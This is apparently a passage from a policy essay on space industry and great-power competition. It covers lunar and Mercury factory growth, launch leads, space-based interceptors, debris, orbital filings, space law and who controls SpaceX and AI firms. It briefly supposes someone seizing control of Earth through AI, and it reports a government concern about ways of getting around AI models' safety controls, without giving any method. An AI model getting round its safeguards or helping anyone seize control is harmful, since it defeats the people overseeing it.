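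AI could raise u by diagnosing faults, planning the work and running more robots than people on Earth could operate. Even by the end of the lunar plan, the robots need only learn tasks from simple positive and negative feedback, a level Metzger and colleagues expected by 2030. Current AI is well beyond that in planning and reasoning, so the harder problem is probably building robots that can work for years in abrasive dust.

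### What anyone has done so far

Nobody has run a mine on the Moon. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, finds in *Moon Mining* (2026) that prototypes have had mixed results. In March 2025 NASA tested a drill on the Moon, but the test ended early because the vehicle carrying it fell on its side in a crater. A soil analyzer and an electric dust shield on the same mission worked. NASA has tested other equipment only on Earth, including an excavator that removes soil up to 1,000 times as fast as similar machines.

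Digging up lunar soil looks easier than turning it into reliable parts. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* describes a prototype excavator that could deliver an estimated 172 kilograms of soil an hour over a short distance, more than eight times what the first lunar set needs. Laboratory experiments have extracted oxygen and mixed metals from imitation lunar soil, but nobody has settled how to refine those metals into alloys engineers could trust.

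Space agencies are still asking whether lunar mining would be worth doing, and the European Space Agency has hired a Polish startup to study the question (Broderick, 2026, *European Space Agency studies whether moon mining can turn a profit*). Astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 for the first time in more than 50 years, and NASA plans to land people there no earlier than 2028 (McElroy and Smagula, 2026, *The road to the asteroid belt runs through the Moon*). NASA also wants a permanent base near the south pole, and China has similar ambitions.

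Asteroid mining is at an even earlier stage. The two most productive sample missions, Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx, together brought back about 127 grams.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a company's public roadmap that ends with factories on the Moon making solar panels and radiators. An electromagnetic launcher would then send AI satellites into deep space, adding 500 to 1,000 terawatts of them a year. The world now uses about 20 terawatts. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) gives a more cautious forecast, in which an autonomous industry takes anywhere from a few decades to a century to develop and depends on Earth for complex equipment during most of that time.

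### Why a few imported parts keep rockets important

If a share f of every new factory has to come from Earth, then

new factory mass per year ≤ mass landed per year / f

*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) discusses a design with an f of 20%. It also estimates that landing one ton near a lunar pole requires launching about four tons to low Earth orbit.

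The table compares a country that launches 14,500 tons a year, the most that 145 approved Starship flights could lift, with one that launches 338 tons, as China did in 2025. Both send everything to the Moon, so the figures are upper limits.

| Share of each factory imported | New factories with 14,500 tons launched | New factories with 338 tons launched |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 tons a year | 420 tons a year |
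| 1% | 360,000 | 8,500 |
| 0.1% | 3.6 million | 85,000 |

In every row, the launch leader can build about 43 times as much. Once either industry reaches its limit, it stops growing exponentially and adds the same amount each year, unless it gets more rockets or needs fewer imports. A launch lead therefore keeps its full value until the factories can make everything themselves.

A country can make up for launching less by importing a smaller share of each factory from Earth. If it launches 338 tons and imports 0.1% of each factory by mass, it could build almost five times as much as a country that launches 14,500 tons and imports 20%. An AI lead could matter a great deal here, because AI could redesign machines to use simpler parts and work out how to make the remaining parts locally.

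The last few imports are likely to be the hardest to replace. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* points out that a factory could make 99% of its mass locally and still depend completely on Earth for electronics, seals or catalysts. Importing chips makes sense at first, because they weigh little and making them requires heavy, precise machinery and very pure chemicals. But an industry that doubles every year needs twice as many chips each year, and Metzger and colleagues calculate that launching even the chips would become too expensive within a few decades. Until then, the countries and companies that control advanced chips could have as much influence over lunar factories as the launch leader does.

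A partly independent industry would still save many launches. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* gives the example of a plant that makes 100 tons of products a year. Over ten years, the plant, its power supply and its imported materials would weigh 284 tons, while the same products imported from Earth would weigh 1,000 tons. Bulk materials offer the largest early savings. Covering a hectare of a Mars base with enough soil to block radiation would take about 63,000 tons of soil, or 630 deliveries of 100 tons if the soil came from Earth.

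The Moon may never supply everything its factories need. Metzger and colleagues say it has every element a healthy industry needs, but *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes a lunar industry that also needs material from asteroids to copy itself completely. Water is limited too. McDowell's *No cities on the Moon* (2026) estimates that the roughly one billion tons of ice that may lie near the poles couldn't support a million people for much more than a century, even with 98% of their water recycled. Factories without people wouldn't need drinking water, but rockets that burn hydrogen from the ice would use it up permanently.

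### How long a launch lead lasts without imports

Now suppose the factories no longer need anything from Earth. If the leader lands R times as much equipment as a rival and both industries double equally fast, the rival stays

log₂(R)

doublings behind. For R = 10 that is 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years if factories double every year. Landing ten times as much equipment is therefore worth the same as landing 3.3 years earlier.

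The smallest useful start doesn't require a lead in launch. Landing the 12 to 41 tons in the plan for the Moon would take 48 to 164 tons in low orbit, and China launched more than that in the first nine months of 2026. China would need suitable landers and machines, but it already has enough rockets. A leader that used 100 Starship flights could land about 2,500 tons, 61 times the 41 tons in the plan, which would put it about six doublings ahead.

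If the rival's factories double faster, it will eventually draw level. The leader's industry doubles every T₁ years and the rival's every T₂ years, so the rival catches up after

log₂(R) / (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

years. With R = 10, T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 0.75, this is 3.32 / 0.333, or about ten years. The table assumes that the leader's factories double every 12 months.

| Leader's starting advantage (R) | Rival doubles every 11 months | Every 9 months | Every 6 months |
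|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 33 years | 9 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 37 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 99 times | 73 years | 20 years | 6.6 years |

The American lead over China in mass launched in 2026 is roughly eight to one, and forecasts of a 99% share for SpaceX or the United States imply a lead of 99 to one. Even the larger lead eventually disappears if the rival's factories double every nine months.

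Better AI and robots may be the most likely reason for one side's factories to double faster, but an AI lead might not last long enough to matter. If a rival starts with a tenth as many factories but its AI lets them double every nine months instead of 12, it gains only about 12% on the larger side in six months. The rival would need to keep its AI lead for ten years to catch up. That would be difficult, because the larger side could buy or copy the better software and immediately send it to its robots by radio.

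A six-month AI lead would matter far more if factories doubled very quickly. If one industry doubled every month and the other every two months, after six months the faster one would have doubled three more times. This eightfold relative gain would be nearly enough to cancel a tenfold launch lead.

### The race to build around the Sun

The Sun's energy is the largest resource in the solar system. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how quickly fully automated machines could build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The machines would take the material from Mercury and start with one square kilometer of solar panels on its surface.

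In one model of mining Mercury to build solar collectors, a third of the sunlight that reaches a collector becomes useful energy, and a tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine megajoules, and half the material is suitable for new collectors. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square meter of collector could lift about a ton of material a year, enough for roughly 135 square meters of new collectors. But each collector takes five years to build and put into orbit, so the total power grows by a factor of only about 2.7 to 3 a year.

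Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would take 31 years to dismantle Mercury and would do most of the work in the last four. If the pace triples every year, almost 99% of the work falls in those four years. Most of the 31 years therefore goes into building up an industry that is still tiny compared with its final size.

The five-year delay matters far more than the size of the first array. With the other assumptions unchanged, cutting the delay to one year would shorten the whole project to roughly ten years. Five years could be a very cautious figure for advanced robots, but the model leaves out the time and material needed to build the mines and factories. Armstrong and Sandberg meant to show that the project is physically possible, not to forecast when anyone would attempt it.

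Some people who work on space governance see capturing the Sun's energy as the second of three stages in a competition for the long-term future. In the first, someone might gain control of the Earth through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody does, someone who captures the Sun's energy might gain control of the solar system. If that doesn't happen either, the competition moves to other stars. One proponent guesses that the first stage has about a 70% chance of settling the outcome and the second about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the third. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could send spacecraft to other stars faster than anyone else and perhaps stop rivals from leaving.

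The argument that the second stage is decisive depends on the advantage of starting first. An industry that triples every year is 3⁴ = 81 times as large after four years. A rival that started four years later with the same technology would have to invest about 80 times as much as the first project to match it immediately, or about $40 billion if the first project cost $500 million.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Capturing a thousandth of that and converting it at the model's one-third efficiency would supply about six billion times as much power as the world uses today.

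The timing is much less certain. The same proponent expects a complete swarm to take 20 to 60 years to build, based on unpublished changes to Armstrong and Sandberg's model, and acknowledges that the range is subjective. If the first mover's lead depends on the growth rate, a threefold uncertainty in construction time means nobody can say how much a four-year delay would matter.

A rival may also have plenty of time to catch up. In the model, half of Mercury, about 1.65 × 10²⁰ tons, is turned into collectors. An industry that started with 1,000 tons would have to double 57 times to use all of that material. A rival that started with a tenth as much could catch up long before that if its factories doubled every nine months and the leader's doubled every 12. A large head start matters more in a race for something small, such as the best ice deposits on the Moon, which the leader could occupy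 after only a few doublings.

### What else the first mover gains

Metzger and colleagues conclude that the first nation to control a self-expanding space industry would have "a perpetual lead in industrial power" over any nation that followed. That is true only if the later nation's factories never grow faster, though the first nation may have ways to prevent them from doing so.

In Forethought's November podcast, Parrack and Davidson discuss several advantages of moving first. The leader can test and improve more designs, gain experience with robots in space and use material that didn't have to be launched. The first two could affect how fast an industry grows, not just how large it is at the start. SpaceX improved the Falcon 9 by flying it often, and a country with plenty of rockets could similarly send a new excavator to the Moon every month, see what broke and send a better one. A rival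 that could manage only one landing a year would learn more slowly, even with equally good AI. The catch-up formula omits this effect because it treats the starting mass and the doubling time as independent.

Local production also reduces the number of launches needed, because each ton made near a lunar pole replaces about four tons launched to low Earth orbit. A country with working factories there could therefore expand its base faster than its rockets alone would allow.

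### Whether events on Earth would settle the matter first

Critics of the three-stage view doubt that a rival would wait four years. If machines can build more machines in space, similar machines can probably do so on Earth, and any country that has them will want to use them immediately. A year's delay would mean giving up at least one doubling, so countries with similar technology would probably start within months of each other. A weaker country might still get ahead by devoting all its resources to space while its rivals concentrated on Earth. It might disguise the project as ordinary asteroid mining, though the proponent quoted above gives that only about a 20% chance of working.

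Secrecy seems even less likely given how immature the technology is. No company or country has made a complete machine from lunar or asteroid material. Developing the missing steps could take a program larger than Apollo, which rivals would surely notice. AGI might do much of the design work quickly, but the machines would still need testing on the Moon or in deep space.

Growth on Earth might also decide the competition before space industry became large enough to matter. By Davidson's argument, a country with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest without expanding into space. Earth has room for much more growth, since ten doublings would raise the world's energy use from 20 terawatts to about 20,000, which is only a little over a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

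In Forethought's podcast, Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether a lead in space could compensate the United States if China's industry on Earth outgrew its own. A rough calculation suggests it couldn't for a long time. China makes about a billion tons of steel a year. An American space industry making 1,000 tons of equipment a year would need about 20 doublings to match that tonnage. If China's industry doubled equally fast, the gap would stay at 20 doublings until growth on Earth slowed. If growth on Earth stopped after ten doublings, the space industry would catch up after 30. That would take 30 years if factories doubled every year, or two and a half years if they doubled every month.

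By then China could have used its larger industry on Earth to build rockets and land far more equipment than the United States had started with. The United States would then keep its lead only if its space industry was already growing faster, or if it could stop China from reaching space.

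## Whether a launch leader could keep rivals out of space

The mildest form of launch denial is refusing to sell launches, and it has a poor record. In the early 1970s France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch Symphonie, an experimental communications satellite. The United States agreed only on the condition that the two countries not use the satellite commercially, which helped persuade European governments to fund their own rocket, Ariane. In March 2022 Russia refused to launch satellites for OneWeb, an internet company based in London. OneWeb switched to American and Indian rockets, and a year later it had enough satellites for global coverage.

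Refusing to launch a rival's payloads hurts only customers who can't get another rocket, and China has its own. To keep China out, a launch leader would have to shoot down Chinese rockets, make orbit too dangerous to cross, or take the best places first.

### Interceptors that could hit rockets as well as missiles

Golden Dome is an American missile defense system that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its most ambitious part would be a fleet of space-based interceptors, satellites that ram a missile while its engines are still burning. During this boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the missile is bright and easy to see, and it hasn't yet released its warheads and decoys.

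The interceptor fleet has to be huge because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the planet at any moment. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which calculates costs for Congress, estimates that the United States would need 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched almost together, or 780 for each missile (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) estimates a need for several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending mostly on how long the missile burns and how quickly the defender reacts. Interceptors also fall out of orbit, and in the paper's model, replacing them costs about a fifth of the original price every year.

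Only a country with a lot of launch capacity could put up such a fleet and keep replacing it. Lewis told Scientific American that the decisive argument against these interceptors in the 1980s was that nobody could launch thousands of satellites. That argument no longer holds, because SpaceX has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites.

A rocket on its way to orbit looks a lot like a missile, and some rockets are converted missiles. Russia's Dnepr launcher used the first two stages of the SS-18 missile and flew from the same silos. Lair and colleagues warn that a defense designed to react within seconds would leave people almost no time to decide, and might shoot down a peaceful space launch by mistake.

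Shooting down space rockets may be easier than defending against missiles. Rockets usually burn for longer, launch from a few well-known sites and seldom take off at the same time. China launched about one every four days in the first nine months of 2026. A fleet of interceptors that could engage ten missiles at once would be overwhelmed by a full Chinese nuclear attack, but in theory it would be more than enough to stop China's launches at their normal rate.

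Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that a few states able to intercept launches could deny their rivals access to space. A Hoover Institution essay on orbital lasers welcomes that prospect and argues that the United States would only need to own such a weapon, because everyone would know the country would use it in a crisis. Everett Dolman's 2002 book *Astropolitik* went further and urged the United States to seize low Earth orbit before anyone else could. Burris (2013), then an Air Force major, called this a "disquieting nostrum" and objected that Dolman read history only through geopolitical and realist theory.

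### How far the program has got

The United States can't do any of this yet. In April 2026 the Space Force gave 12 companies, including SpaceX, prototype contracts for space-based interceptors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Space Force doles out contracts for space-based interceptors* (2026). By August all 12 had passed the first of four tests, which covered designs and components on the ground (Breaking Defense, *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone*, 2026). Flight tests should start in 2027. The original plan for the competition schedules the first intercept attempt for June 2029.

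Officials nevertheless promise a first version of Golden Dome by the summer of 2028 and the full system by 2035. The 2028 version would mostly connect existing defenses, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says he will decide whether to produce interceptors only after the companies show that the weapons are effective, affordable and can be built in large numbers. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reported in May that space-based interceptors were no longer an intrinsic part of the program.

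Cost is the main reason for doubt. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors making up about 70% of the acquisition cost. Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion. He says outsiders don't understand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it. In November, Senate appropriators objected to the program's reliance on one-time funding and asked for an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

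The United States therefore looks unlikely to have a working fleet before the early 2030s, and it may never build one. By then, China could plausibly be launching as much as SpaceX does today with the Falcon 9.

### How rivals could fight back

In Forethought's November podcast, Parrack and Davidson discuss whether the United States could use its launch lead to "pull up the ladder" and lock rivals out of space. They consider four ways rivals might respond: jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Jamming and hacking would target the links and software that an interceptor fleet needs to act within seconds. Lasers can blind its sensors. Strikes on launch sites would stop the supply of replacements, so the fleet would shrink even if rivals didn't attack the satellites.

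Russia and China already have some anti-satellite weapons. According to Goswami's *Seizing the Orbital High Ground* (2026), Russia has deployed a laser to dazzle reconnaissance satellites and tested a ground-launched anti-satellite missile in 2021. A 1990 American study put the cost advantage of small ground-launched weapons over undefended interceptors at about 40 to one. Lair and colleagues think today's anti-satellite weapons cost much more than that study assumed, and cheap launches have since made satellites easier to replace. The US military is also spreading its functions over hundreds of small satellites, so that losing a few matters less.

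Nuclear deterrence makes a blockade even more dangerous. Deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 300 missiles and an attack destroys 270. A missile shield that could never stop 300 missiles might stop most of the remaining 30, so the country could no longer count on retaliating. Even a limited shield can therefore look like preparation for a first strike.

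A fleet able to shut China out of space would be hard to distinguish from a fleet meant to disarm it. China would have reason to attack the fleet before it was complete, or to build many more missiles. China may also overestimate the threat. Starlink satellites carry no weapons, but an internal Chinese study from 2020 claimed that Starlink could intercept hundreds of missiles, according to *Rethinking Strategic Competition in Space and Space in Strategic Competition* (Wesson, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a summary of a workshop at an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

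The workshop favored defenses against limited strikes, but found no political basis in the United States for trying to negate the Russian and Chinese deterrents. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to deny access to space but refrain from using it. A loose precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from getting its own.

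### Whether debris could close the way out

Satellites move so fast that a fragment smaller than a pea can destroy one. Each collision creates more fragments, and above some density, collisions would add debris faster than the atmosphere removes it. This runaway process is called Kessler syndrome, after Donald Kessler, the NASA scientist who described it in 1978.

In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse asks whether debris could trap everyone on Earth. He thinks a cascade of collisions is more likely than not within about ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep breaking disposal rules and nobody gets much better at avoiding or removing debris. He thinks it is less likely than not with better practices.

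He estimates the danger with a simple model. The expected number of destructive collisions is

E = nσvT

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic meter, σ is the area the spacecraft exposes, v is its speed relative to the fragments and T is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e^(−E). A satellite stays among the debris for years, but a rocket leaving for deep space crosses the worst of it in about eight minutes.

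| | Destructive hits per satellite per year | Chance of losing a departing rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 2 million |
| After a severe accidental cascade | 2 | 0.5% |
| The same, with 50 times the mass in orbit | 100 | 22% |

These estimates are pessimistic. In the worst case, getting one rocket through would take about 1.28 launches, so each success would cost at least 28% more. In less extreme cascades, the extra cost would be negligible. Satellites would fare far worse, because at 100 hits a year an unprotected one would last less than four days on average.

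A cascade would therefore ruin Starlink and any orbital data centers but leave the Moon within reach. A launch leader would lose much more than it gained. SpaceX owns most working satellites, so the threat of debris is more useful to a country with little in orbit to lose. Moorhouse takes the threat from a rogue state in that position seriously, though he isn't sure why it would choose debris over other ways of causing widespread damage. Losing satellites that detect missile launches and verify arms control agreements could also make a nuclear first strike more tempting.

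A launch leader might have more reason to create debris if it already had a self-sustaining industry beyond Earth. It could then try to keep space for itself by leaving debris in orbit around Earth. Moorhouse worries more about deliberate debris than about accidents because, on his most pessimistic assumptions, deliberate debris could stop unshielded rockets altogether. But he thinks shielding would more likely than not let rockets through eventually. The International Space Station has survived more than two decades of small impacts behind layered shields. Large rockets need proportionally less shielding than small ones because their volume grows faster than their surface area.

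Other countries would also have time to react. A government could hardly prepare such an operation quickly or in secret, and it would have to keep adding debris as the smallest pieces fell back to Earth. Moorhouse calls his work a rough research note. He is especially unsure how well shields would work against the most damaging debris and whether governments could agree on inspections. He also didn't study attacks on rockets or launch sites, which he says could be far more effective than debris.

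### Who gets the orbits and frequencies

A launch leader could also exclude rivals without attacking anything, by filling the best orbits first. No international body assigns places in low Earth orbit, but governments file with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, for the right to use radio frequencies from particular orbits. Companies apply through their own governments, which in the United States means through the FCC. Earlier filings generally have priority, and later applicants have to negotiate so that their signals don't interfere.

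In geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, assigning frequencies comes close to assigning physical positions. Satellites that use the same frequencies to serve the same region usually need to be about two degrees apart, so the whole ring has about 180 places for each set of frequencies. The ITU reserves some capacity there for every country, including those that have never launched anything.

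Filing for satellites in low orbit costs little, and countries file for enormous numbers of them. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 in 2021, and Chinese organizations filed for about 200,000 in December 2025. To discourage such claims, the ITU gives an operator seven years to start using its frequencies. After those seven years, the operator has two years to deploy 10% of the constellation, five years to deploy half and seven years to deploy all of it. If it falls behind, the ITU reduces the number of satellites in the filing.

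A country can file for any number of satellites, but to keep its priority it needs the rockets to launch them on time. For the Chinese filings, the first 10% is about 20,000 satellites, due by the end of 2034. At the rate Chinese owners put up satellites in 2026, launching that many would take more than 40 years.

Low orbit is filling up. The number of satellites grew from 1,500 in 2019 to over 13,000 in 2025, according to SCSP's *AI+ Space*. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *SpaceX’s hold over orbit matches East India Company’s grip on maritime trade* (2026) argues that SpaceX is quickly taking up the orbital slots and frequencies that startups need.

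There is still a lot of physical room in orbit. A million satellites spread evenly over a single shell 550 kilometers up would be about 25 kilometers apart. But a satellite travels that far in a little over three seconds, and satellites constantly cross each other's paths. Operators can share the space only if they tell each other where their satellites are going and move one when two come too close.

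Dawn-dusk orbits, which suit orbital data centers, are scarcer. At any one height they form something close to a single ring around the Earth. With ten kilometers between satellites, the ring at 550 kilometers would hold about 4,300. A million satellites would need about 230 such rings. If the rings were a kilometer apart, they would take up nearly half of the band that the Starmind license covers. One operator could pack its own satellites much more tightly, as Google plans to do, but two operators that didn't trust each other would need wider gaps. The first to arrive could therefore make the band much less useful to the second.

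So far, companies that filed late for frequencies have mostly faced extra expense and delay. SpaceX itself filed later than OneWeb for some of the frequencies Starlink uses, but it launched far more satellites, and the two companies later agreed on how to share. In 2025 SpaceX also agreed to pay EchoStar, another American company, about $17 billion for frequencies, so a latecomer with enough money can buy them. Each government also decides who may transmit on its territory, so SpaceX can't use Starlink's priority to force China to admit it or to stop a Chinese constellation from serving Chinese customers.

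### What the law forbids

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, China and Russia. Article I gives all states the right to explore and use space without discrimination, and free access to all areas of the Moon and other celestial bodies. A peacetime blockade would plainly violate that article. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not conventional ones such as interceptors.

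Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating space or celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means." Building a base beside a lunar ice deposit would therefore not give the United States ownership of the land under the base.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company can own the ice it digs up. A 2015 American law allows this, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the ocean. Critics reply that a company that removes all the ice from a crater has effectively appropriated the crater. Lunar ice also doesn't replenish itself as fish stocks do. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put mining under international rules, but none of the leading space powers joined it.

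The Artemis Accords, a set of principles the United States introduced in 2020, support the American position on mining. They also allow "safety zones" around lunar operations, where others are expected to avoid harmful interference. The zones are supposed to be temporary and no larger than necessary, but a leader with dozens of sites near the lunar poles could still hold most of the good ground without formally claiming any of it. China and Russia haven't signed the accords.

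No court can force a major power to comply with any of this. In 2023 and 2024 an ITU board sided with Iran, which had complained that Starlink was operating there without permission, but terminals in Iran kept working. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice. Participants in the Livermore workshop were glad the treaty had survived, though some expected new space capabilities to test it.

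The Outer Space Treaty still makes it harder for a launch leader to keep rivals out. A country that openly broke Article I would give its allies a reason to oppose it and would lose the legal protection for its own satellites. But the treaty does little against a leader that fills orbits and lunar sites gradually, because the leader can defend each step as ordinary use.

### Whether denial is likely, and which side AI would help

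A launch leader is unlikely to shoot down a major rival's rockets in peacetime. It would need a fleet that doesn't exist yet, it would be attacking a nuclear power, and it would have more satellites to lose than anyone else. In a war, both sides might attack rockets and satellites, and the side with more launch capacity could replace its losses faster. The leader is much more likely to occupy good locations gradually, which would matter most where they are scarce, as with dawn-dusk orbits and lunar ice.

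Even a blockade that delayed the rival by only a few years could leave it far behind in a fast-growing space industry.

AI could help the blocker sort rockets from missiles within seconds and direct thousands of interceptors at once. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, says the interceptors must be integrated with AI. But AI could help the blocked side too, by finding weaknesses in the blocker's software and designing better shields or rockets that are cheaper to lose.

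How much either side gains depends on what the rival is trying to do. A rival that wanted thousands of satellites would fail if it lost most of its rockets, but one that wanted to start a lunar industry might need only a few successful launches. The smallest plan for the Moon needs about 48 tons in low orbit, or three flights of a partly reusable rocket like the Falcon 9. Suppose the rival launches 50 of these rockets, and each has the same independent chance of getting through.

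| Share of rockets the blocker stops | Expected number that get through | Chance that at least three get through |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | over 99% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 46% |
| 99% | 0.5 | about 1% |

A leader trying to keep rivals out of space would have to stop almost every rocket, so a modest advantage in AI could decide the outcome for either side. In practice, a rival might give up long before launching a fiftieth rocket, or attack the interceptors instead. The leader could also attack any rival machines that reached the Moon.

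If both sides have equally good AI, the side trying to launch probably has the easier task. An interceptor fleet depends on sensors, radio links and software that have to work together within seconds, every day for years. A rocket can fly with little outside help, and its owner can choose when to launch. An AI lead of a few months would help the blocking side only if its fleet was already in orbit, and building one would take years at today's pace.

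A much larger AI lead could change this, for instance by letting one country disable another's nuclear forces. The leading country could then stop its rival's rockets with little fear of retaliation. But it could also stop them on the ground, without thousands of interceptors in orbit.

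## Whether companies or governments would hold the advantage

Private companies, rather than the US government, hold the country's leads in frontier AI and in space. Officials who want to use either lead against another country have to buy from these companies, persuade them or compel them. The companies are also buying from each other.

### How AI and rocket companies are joining up

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of Grok, on 2 February 2026. Musk already controlled both companies, so the merger didn't bring in an outside AI lab. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a later version of its prospectus, combines the two companies' results for earlier years as well. On that basis, capital spending in 2025 was $12.7 billion on AI and $3.8 billion on the Space segment. The AI segment lost $6.4 billion, more than the $4.4 billion that Starlink's segment earned.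 Grok was still behind the best models in late 2026, so being part of the leading rocket company and spending heavily on chips evidently doesn't put an AI lab ahead.

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent one of its largest data centers to a competitor, Anthropic. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic would get access to Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* reported that Anthropic was short of computing power and had been limiting how much customers could use Claude. The deal gave Anthropic over 300 megawatts within a month, roughly a third of the one gigawatt or so that SpaceX's AI data centers had that spring.

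Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*. That is $15 billion a year, equal to 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Spread over the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1, it is about $7.80 per chip per hour, more than a newer B300 rented for in November. Either Anthropic is paying a high price because it needed computing quickly, or the payments cover more than Colossus 1. The payments probably also explain much of the growth that made AI a bigger business for SpaceX than Starlink by the third quarter.

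Anthropic also expressed interest in developing several gigawatts of orbital computing with SpaceX, though that isn't an order.

Google and Amazon have ties to both industries too. In 2015 Google and the investment firm Fidelity paid $1 billion for about a tenth of SpaceX. Google has since invested billions in Anthropic, as has Amazon, which also supplies Anthropic with computing power. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns Blue Origin, but the two companies are separate, and Amazon has bought launches from SpaceX as well.

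An AI leader doesn't need to own rockets as long as someone will sell it launches. So far SpaceX has sold launches to its competitors when they offered a high enough price. It would have more reason to refuse if Grok came close to the lead, or if orbit became the only place with room for new data centers.

### Who controls SpaceX

After the share sale in June 2026, Musk held about 82% of the votes in SpaceX, according to its prospectus. The company has two main kinds of shares. Investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. If Class B makes up a fraction f of all shares, its share of the votes is

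10f / (1 + 9f)

At f = 1/11 this is exactly half, so someone who owned all the Class B shares could control the company with about 9% of its stock. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board by themselves, so Musk could lose his overall majority and still choose most of the directors if he held most of the Class B votes. According to Fortune (2026), his control also exempts SpaceX from some of Nasdaq's governance rules.

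This concentration matters because SpaceX's services have become important in wars and diplomacy. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In June 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made the service less dependent on Musk's goodwill.

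A dispute in June 2025 tested the US government's dependence on SpaceX. President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, then withdrew the threat within hours. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, argue that losing Dragon would effectively have cut the government off from the International Space Station. This slightly overstates the case, because Americans also fly there on Russian capsules, but relying on Russia would have been unattractive. According to The Wall Street Journal, the administration then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that it couldn't do without most of them.

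### What the government can do

The government's most routine power is licensing. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that delays at the FAA or the FCC could disrupt its plans. At the time, FAA rules didn't allow Starship to return to its launch site without a waiver. SpaceX caught a Ship there in November, so the FAA must have agreed. Full reuse, which Starship's low costs depend on, therefore requires the government's consent.

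A government can stop a company from launching by refusing it a license, but that doesn't make the company do anything useful. Grounding the Falcon 9 would also delay the U.S. government's own satellites and astronauts.

Officials can attach conditions to government contracts. But CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that SpaceX's dominance reduces the government's bargaining power. It recommends that the government keep dividing launches among several companies.

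The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June memorandum requiring agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or change an AI system American forces depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that the government can't build better models than the leading companies, so it tries to influence them with large contracts and joint security research. If a company breaks the rule, the final penalty is losing the contract, which works only if the government can find another supplier.

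Export controls are more forceful. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut the models off for every customer to ensure it complied.

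Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that it needs an export license. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of getting around the models' safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. The order shut down two of the world's most capable AI models overnight, though Anthropic has since released newer versions of both.

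The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president make companies accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. It is less clear whether the law could force a company to sell a product without its usual restrictions.

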